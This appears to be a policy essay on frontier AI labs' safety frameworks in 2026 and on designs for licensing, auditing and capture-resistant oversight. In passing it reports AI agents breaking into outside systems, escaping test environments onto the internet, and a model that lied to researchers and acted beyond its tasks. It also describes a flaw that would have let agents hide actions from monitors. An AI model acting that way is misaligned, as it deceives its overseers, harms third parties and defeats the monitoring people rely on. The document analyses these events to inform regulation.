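The institute takes a side in this debate. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which it announces on the same site as its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Most of its money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The reviewers include Robert Trager, a co-author of the July 2023 paper, and Sneha Revanur, president of Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works. Each reviewer's grades are confidential,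 so readers can't tell whether one or two harsh graders lowered the averages. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method does not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the survey.

The index also shows how little outside graders can see. It ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because the company used many external testers. Within about a week of publication, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the index had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards.

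### When a lab changes a promise

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

A lab that openly rewrites a promise before acting against it has not, in the narrowest sense, broken it. The main example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change in advance but still considers it a broken promise, because people had relied on the old policy. He expects it to make later agreements harder among labs and between labs and governments. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the specific commitments, argued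 for the rewrite. He maintains that those commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

Anthropic has already met one of the new goals. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October. It had claimed only "moderate confidence" of success, so it had not picked a goal it was sure to meet. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

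### Late reports and hurried tests

Some of the clearest lapses date from 2024 and 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at the Seoul summit. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

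Both excuses may have been reasonable, but in each case the duty to report depended on a label the company gave its own product, "experimental" or "not frontier".

Testing time also shrank. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Rushed tests did not break any rule in OpenAI's framework, but that is more a weakness of the framework than a defence of the company, because the framework set no minimum number of days for testing.

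Two revisions also came shortly before model launches. OpenAI published its April 2025 framework, including the clause on rivals without comparable safeguards, one day before it released o3. Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level of protection.

This timing could be innocent, since staff find out in the weeks before a launch which rules they cannot follow in practice. But if a company can edit a rule days before it applies, the company's compliance with that rule is weak evidence of anything.

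Opus 4 is also one of the better examples of compliance. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections, as its policy required. These include classifiers, which use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

### What the labs held back in 2026

| When | Lab | What it held back | Apparent trigger |
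|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Astra's advanced hacking skills, from ordinary users | A Critical rating under its framework |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model that got onto the internet |
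| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Misbehaviour in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | New advanced models, and the start of its next training run for six weeks | Safeguards that had not kept up |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence in favor of the frameworks. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The company's previous flagship had scored 78.5%. OpenAI then gave Astra, its most valuable product, its highest risk rating. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit, and OpenAI planned to let verified security specialists do more. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no connection to Astra, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен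 интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, so the rating was not simply a reaction to what Astra had done.

Still, the rollout began within days of the rating. The framework had not defined the safeguards a Critical model needed, so nobody outside the company can say whether Astra had enough. A cynical interpretation is that the company also promoted Astra by describing it as dangerously good at hacking.

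*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These are problems of behaviour, whereas OpenAI's framework sorts models mainly by capability, and the report doesn't mention a threshold. Staff seem to have found the model untrustworthy, and the company listened to them. The model would also have been a poor product, because customers were supposed to leave it working alone for long stretches, and few would want to do that with a model that lies about its work.

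Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI kept training and testing models at a smaller scale during the August pause, to see how they behaved under its new protections.

### Who noticed the problems

During 2026, agents from several companies, including all three labs, got into outside systems without permission, mostly during cybersecurity tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases, and how they came to light is a fairly good test of self-policing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models were responsible. Nine days after that announcement, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins it had found by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies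 in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

A victim found the first case, and a journalist prompted the disclosure of the last. Anthropic found its own cases, which counts in its favour, but it reported them when every lab had a strong reason to check.

Outsiders also found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed or left open. In October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

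During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. Using previously unknown flaws, they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after it had stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such embarrassing results. But it did this work only after a break-in at another company and then a second escape, because its framework had not prompted it to do so earlier.

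### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's case fits the frameworks least. In February 2026 the company gave up its pledge to hold back models without adequate protection, but on 30 November it held some back anyway. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, it had postponed launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. The old policy would have required something close to this, but the current one did not.

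Anthropic also moved the start of its next big training run from November to January and transferred more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects. Amodei called the extra six weeks a proactive step and said no particular risk had prompted it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

If a lab can drop a promise and then act roughly as if it had kept it, a framework's text is a poor guide to conduct, whether or not it contains a given promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Anthropic down in June for deleting the pledge, but they could not have foreseen the delay.

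Anthropic was under heavy outside pressure by November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Amodei had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic had then kept releasing models. This pressure probably mattered, but its effect can't be separated from that of sincere worry, because the events that angered critics would also have alarmed anyone inside the lab who took the risks seriously.

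### Cost as evidence of motive

A company that cares only about profit will still behave safely when doing so costs little or when it would otherwise be sued. A lab's restraint is therefore evidence about its motives only if the lab gives up something it doesn't get back.

Six weeks is a significant delay, about a third of the four months by which open models trail the best closed ones, and other leading labs are probably closer than that. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". A lab whose only aim was to stay ahead would not have announced such a delay eleven days after selling shares to the public, with no regulator forcing it to. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of OpenAI's decision to drop a finished model it had planned to sell in October.

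But the labs recovered some of what they gave up. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that investors expected a large loss. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, while it had stopped training its strongest ones, so the pause did not interrupt its sales. After Hugging Face, both companies also needed to reassure customers and legislators.

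*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's theory of its own influence as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible behaviour attracts good staff and competitors copy it to keep up. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down their reason. If he is right, the public benefits. But attracting staff also offsets some of the commercial disadvantage of restraint, so a purely commercial firm that understood this might do some of the same things.

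On balance, the record of 2026 is evidence against pure self-interest, more clearly for Anthropic than for OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence against mixed motives, where a lab gives up some profit for safety but stops when it would lose too much. For example, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, as a precaution against AI that improves itself without human control. Amodei wants a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will therefore accept, on its own, about a fifth of the delay it thinks the industry needs. That is quite rational for a company with competitors, which is the best reason to have the law.

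Following its framework may also become more expensive for Anthropic. Its co-founders each hold shares worth over $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no such stake, can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could use this route in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests. They have not done so, and the November delay suggests they don't want to. Legislators still have to plan for the possibility that the founders will disagree with the Trust.

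Even if the labs were sincere, that would not settle who should make these decisions. In 2026 each lab chose for itself when a model was too dangerous, how long to stop and what would count as fixed. OpenAI may well have been right that its systems were safe enough on 1 October, but it was losing money every day it waited, and it could start again without anyone else's agreement.

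## Ways to make frontier AI oversight harder to capture

If a lab should not decide alone when its own model is safe, somebody else has to decide, and the lab will have a reason to influence that person. No institution removes that incentive, but some arrangements make influence harder to exert or easier to notice, and several have a track record in other industries.

In a footnote to the July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested four safeguards against capture. A government could involve many interest groups in writing the rules, rely on independent experts and regularly reassess the rules, make officials wait before they join a company they regulated, and rotate jobs inside the regulator. They cited two works in support but did not discuss how well these measures would suit AI.

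### Officials and their next employers

Officials who hope to work for a lab have a reason not to annoy it. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found what looks like this effect at the US patent office, where examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and were also more generous to other likely employers. A cooling-off period weakens this incentive because officials have to wait before taking the job.

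In AI, the wait could also keep good people out of government, since an engineer may refuse a public job that ends with two years away from the industry. Wei and colleagues accept that limits on moving between government and industry must still let government get the expertise it needs. One of their interviewees said that ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in technology than in older fields, because their staff often don't know what jobs at an AI company involve.

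Wei and colleagues also suggest better salaries and working conditions, so that fewer officials want to leave. Higher pay would also make the regulator less dependent on the labs' own experts, but skilled evaluators are expensive. If each cost a hypothetical $1 million a year, including computing, the whole $10 million budget of CAISSI, the federal testing centre, would pay for ten. Money may not be enough either. METR recruits from the same small group of people, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough staff despite its recent fundraising.

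A regulator's source of funding also affects how easily it can be captured. Congress can cut an appropriation, and the FDA negotiates its user fees with drug makers. A levy at a rate fixed in law would avoid that negotiation, though companies could still lobby to lower the rate.

Rotation stops one official from growing close to one company. The best evidence comes from American banking, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They traced the states' leniency mostly to concern for local economies and found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry. Alternating examiners can therefore expose leniency whatever its cause. The drawback for AI is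 that an official may need a year to understand how one lab trains and monitors its models, and rotation loses that knowledge. A second team that repeats part of the work would expose leniency while losing less of it.

Regularly reassessing rules helps when they have gone out of date or when only incumbents can still meet them, but each review is also another chance to lobby.

### Letting outsiders into the process

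Inviting many groups to comment is the weakest form of participation, because officials can read the comments and ignore them. The invitation also tends to come late. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a proposal may matter most, because it "fixes what [a draft] law looks like", and that powerful companies may be more involved then. Whittlestone had the same worry about the July paper.

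Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a much stronger safeguard, which they called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would have the legal right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part when the regulator negotiates with a company, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that had won over the officials would still have to deal with the group.

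A regulated company could try to win over the public interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the group's role to be contestable, so that a rival organisation could replace it if it grew too friendly with the company.

The right to sue is at least workable, since two American environmental laws, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, let citizens sue polluters when the government does not. Sharing all of the regulator's information would be harder for AI. A file on a frontier model might explain how testers got it to help with a pathogen, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A few members of the group could get security clearance, but they could not tell their supporters much about what they had read.

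Which group gets the seat also matters. An AI safety organisation would probably notice a regulator that approves models too easily, but it might not mind one that keeps newcomers out. The opposite would be true of an association of small developers. Since both kinds of capture are possible, a legislature could reasonably give standing to one group of each type.

Disclosure is a less demanding option. American lobbying reports show how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not what it asked for. A rule could require officials and legislators to publish their meetings with companies and any draft text a company gives them. The best argument for such a rule comes from October 2026, when critics read the leaked draft of Anthropic's bill and the company promised changes within days.

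Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another had been to dinners where the hosts "stretched" the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Companies could also stop writing things down. Many interviewees thought no targeted remedy would work against a shared outlook between regulators and the people they regulate.

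### Covering companies instead of models

Companies can weaken a law less visibly by influencing its technical definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that officials must settle when they set a compute threshold, such as whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data, to run training that fails halfway and restarts, or to test an experimental technique that turns out not to help. Each answer could move a model above or below the threshold, and the labs know more about the subject than the officials who have to decide.

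One proposal would regulate the company itself. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. An auditor can check that from the company's accounts. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses the same figure as one of its tests.

This blocks entry-barrier capture for developers below the threshold, who have no duties under the law. It also gives lobbyists fewer definitions to influence. A rule about releases, for instance, has to specify when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to add serious risk, whatever the company calls the result. They also warn against a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers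 a reason not to look for those capabilities.

A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already treats closely related firms as one in banking and labour cases, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they lack "any very good answer" to how government should handle dangerous models built by smaller developers.

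Covering so few companies creates another weakness. A regulator that supervises five to ten firms gets most of its information from them, and many of its staff will later work for them. The threshold protects small competitors but does nothing to keep the regulator independent of the large companies.

### Courts and competition authorities

If a licence also protects its holder from lawsuits, a company that captures the regulator gets immunity along with permission to operate. If the law keeps licence holders liable, the company can still be sued even after capturing the regulator.

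In American law, federal approval of a product sometimes shields its maker from injury lawsuits and sometimes doesn't. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's injury claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection keep her award against the drug's maker, although the FDA had approved the label. Congress had put a clause overriding state requirements in the law on devices, but not in the law on drugs. A legislature can therefore choose either result for AI by including or omitting such a clause.

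Judges and juries don't depend on the labs for expertise or future jobs the way a specialist regulator might. A lab that expects to be sued also has a reason to act on a danger the regulator missed. But lawsuits come after the harm, and even the richest lab could not compensate the victims of a pandemic. Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

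Competition powers address a different temptation, which is to keep out new products and companies because people blame a safety official for a disaster but hardly ever for a product that never appeared. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air travel and never approved a new major airline, or "trunk carrier", in 40 years.

One remedy is to have a second agency review licences for their effects on competition. From 1970, American law required an antitrust review of applications to build commercial nuclear plants, with advice from the attorney general. For AI, a competition authority could comment on draft safety rules, examine licence refusals, and decide whether labs may agree to slow down, for how long and on what terms. Labs that wanted to slow down together would then have to persuade an agency whose job is to scrutinise such agreements, which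 partly answers Sacks's complaint about a cartel.

Congress ended the nuclear reviews for new applications in 2005, partly because other agencies already enforced antitrust law. A competition official would also have trouble judging whether a delay prevents harm, and might ask the safety regulator.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the company it audits knows that the company can hire a different one next year. People usually have to guess how much this distorts the results, because nobody measures what an honest auditor would have found.

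In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial of a different system, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half of 473 factories under the old arrangement. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

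Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories responded by polluting less.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the factory neither chose nor paid them. This suggests that the less truthful reports under the old system came more from the incentives than from a few dishonest auditors. But the trial tested the changes mostly as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks.

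The back-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again next week, but a second team can't measure the probability that a model will help somebody kill thousands of people. The second team can repeat a capability test, which helps somewhat against an evaluator who leaves out an awkward result but won't reveal that both teams chose the wrong test.

Random re-checks are also less effective when each auditor files few reports. If a regulator re-checks one report in five, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who falsifies two has a 36% chance. Pollution auditors visit many factories, but an AI evaluator may assess only a few frontier models a year, so a regulator would have to repeat part of nearly every evaluation. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators,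 and only a handful of organisations can do this work.

California's two auditing bills do more to supervise auditors than to change who hires them. In its 2025 drafts, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and revoke the designation of any that lost their independence from the industry. Certification was voluntary, so a developer could choose whichever designated body it expected to be most lenient. The drafts also gave certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. Keeping developers liable after certification is meant to prevent this combination of permission and immunity. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. That should help against fraud, but it does less about auditors who follow the rules but always give the client the benefit of the doubt.

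Illinois's SB 315 and any later audit law need the same scrutiny. Calling an auditor independent changes little if the developer can choose it, pay it and replace it the following year.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Very little |
| Gujarat, trial | Random draw | Central fund | Engineers repeat some measurements |
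| SB 813, 2025 drafts | The developer, from a state list | The developer | Attorney general can remove it from the list |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The lab | The lab | Evaluators could certify themselves |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Readers of its public reports |

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei announced a plan to give outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed on 15 October that a METR team had started. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

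CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

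That is a large improvement on METR's first work with the labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, that it had no right to publish its findings, and that nobody should consider those models audited.

A few days before this improvement, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's terms are also the best on offer. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic decides which tier each evaluator belongs in, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason to please the company.

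Critics have questioned whether METR itself is independent. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case that it is not independent. It starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Rules for accountants would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, that METR accepts free use of the labs' models, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

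The argument about money is more complicated. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which pays for much AI safety work. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and more recently METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR all along but concedes that this can't be proved.

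Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a stronger version from the writer Kevin Bass, who claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares ultimately support METR. Protos had not checked the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive says the shares did not go to Coefficient.

METR describes stricter funding rules than these criticisms might suggest. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder wrote that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations from the labs' employees or at their direction. On its website, METR acknowledges that labs give it free access to their models and tokens, and says it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta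 por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months and that its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts.

Other evaluators have different funding rules. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the non-profit got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. It had done no paid evaluations. Transluce designed the policy to fit an industry standard that requires evaluators to publish rules on conflicts of interest, so an evaluator can apparently meet that standard while taking more than a third of its income from the staff of two labs, which METR's own rules would not allow.

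The objection to METR's funding is weaker than the objection to its social ties. A donor several steps away has little control over a report, and METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including flaws in the company's monitoring. The social ties are harder to dismiss, since people go easy on friends without being paid to. But almost anyone competent to examine a frontier model has worked or trained with people at the labs, so a government inspectorate that hired the same people would have the same ties.

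Anthropic's power to end the arrangement looks like the most important of these problems, though Gyges ranks it as the least. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the firms they watch, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. If a public body had assigned METR to Anthropic and paid for the work, the company could not punish an unfavorable report by withdrawing access, and METR's donors would matter less. METR would also stop depending on Anthropic's goodwill for the access it needs for its other research.

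### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different way to bring in private expertise. Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and compete to find cheaper or better methods. Government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences.

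Both authors had ties to labs, Clark to Anthropic and Hadfield to OpenAI, but their scheme addresses some routes to capture. Officials would judge results, so they would not need to match the labs' knowledge of every technique. A new company could choose another regulator if one regulator's rules didn't suit it, which is impossible with a single licensing board.

The same freedom lets a lab look for the most lenient regulator. Before 2008, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this by watching outcomes. Watching outcomes could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lax regulator and a strict one would both have a perfect record until the first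 disaster.

Government could assign each lab to a private regulator, as the Gujarat trial assigned auditors. That would remove regulators' incentive to be lenient, but also most of the competition that was supposed to produce better methods.

### The 2023 licence, redesigned

Suppose a legislature adopts the July paper's deployment licence with the features above. (Apart from the $1 billion threshold, the figures are invented.)

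The law covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One leading lab spends $10 billion, a challenger spends $1.2 billion, and a start-up spends $300 million, so the start-up needs no licence. Covered developers pay 0.1% of that spending into a fund, so the leader pays $10 million and the challenger $1.2 million.

When the challenger finishes a model, the regulator draws an evaluator at random from an approved pool, excluding any with close ties to the challenger or its main rivals. The fund pays, and a second evaluator repeats part of the tests. The regulator has 90 days to decide on each application and must publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

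Suppose the evaluators find that the model would help a novice make a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to defeat, so the regulator refuses the licence. The challenger complains that the leader already sells an equally dangerous model. In this version of the law, models already on sale must pass the same tests within six months and get no permanent exemption like Marlboro's. A small developers' association with legal standing can inspect the file and sue if the regulator treats the leader more gently, and a safety group can sue if the regulator approves either model against the evidence. The competition authority reviews the refusal. Licence holders can still be sued, and the law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

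This arrangement answers much of the entry-barrier objection. The start-up is exempt, the challenger's costs are proportional to its size, and the leader cannot choose its own examiner. The common deadline also limits how much the leader gains from being familiar to the regulator.

Howard's objection to concentrated power would still apply almost in full, because officials would decide who could release what, and the safety standards might still rule out open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about everyone depending on the same few systems would also remain.

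The 90-day wait would remain even under an impartial regulator, so Sacks's complaint that models would wait in line would apply just as much. Foreign developers would not have to wait.

Critics who fear weak rules would also have remaining objections. The evaluators might run tests that miss the real danger, and random assignment can't fix that. If the pool had only five qualified evaluators and three had ties to the applicant or its rivals, the draw would be between two. A president could appoint a regulator who did not want to refuse anything. Fixed terms and a ban on dismissal without cause would help only if the courts upheld them.

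The design also has to pass a legislature that the labs are lobbying, and most of its protections depend on short clauses. A change of a few words would let the developer select its evaluator, as Anthropic's October draft did.
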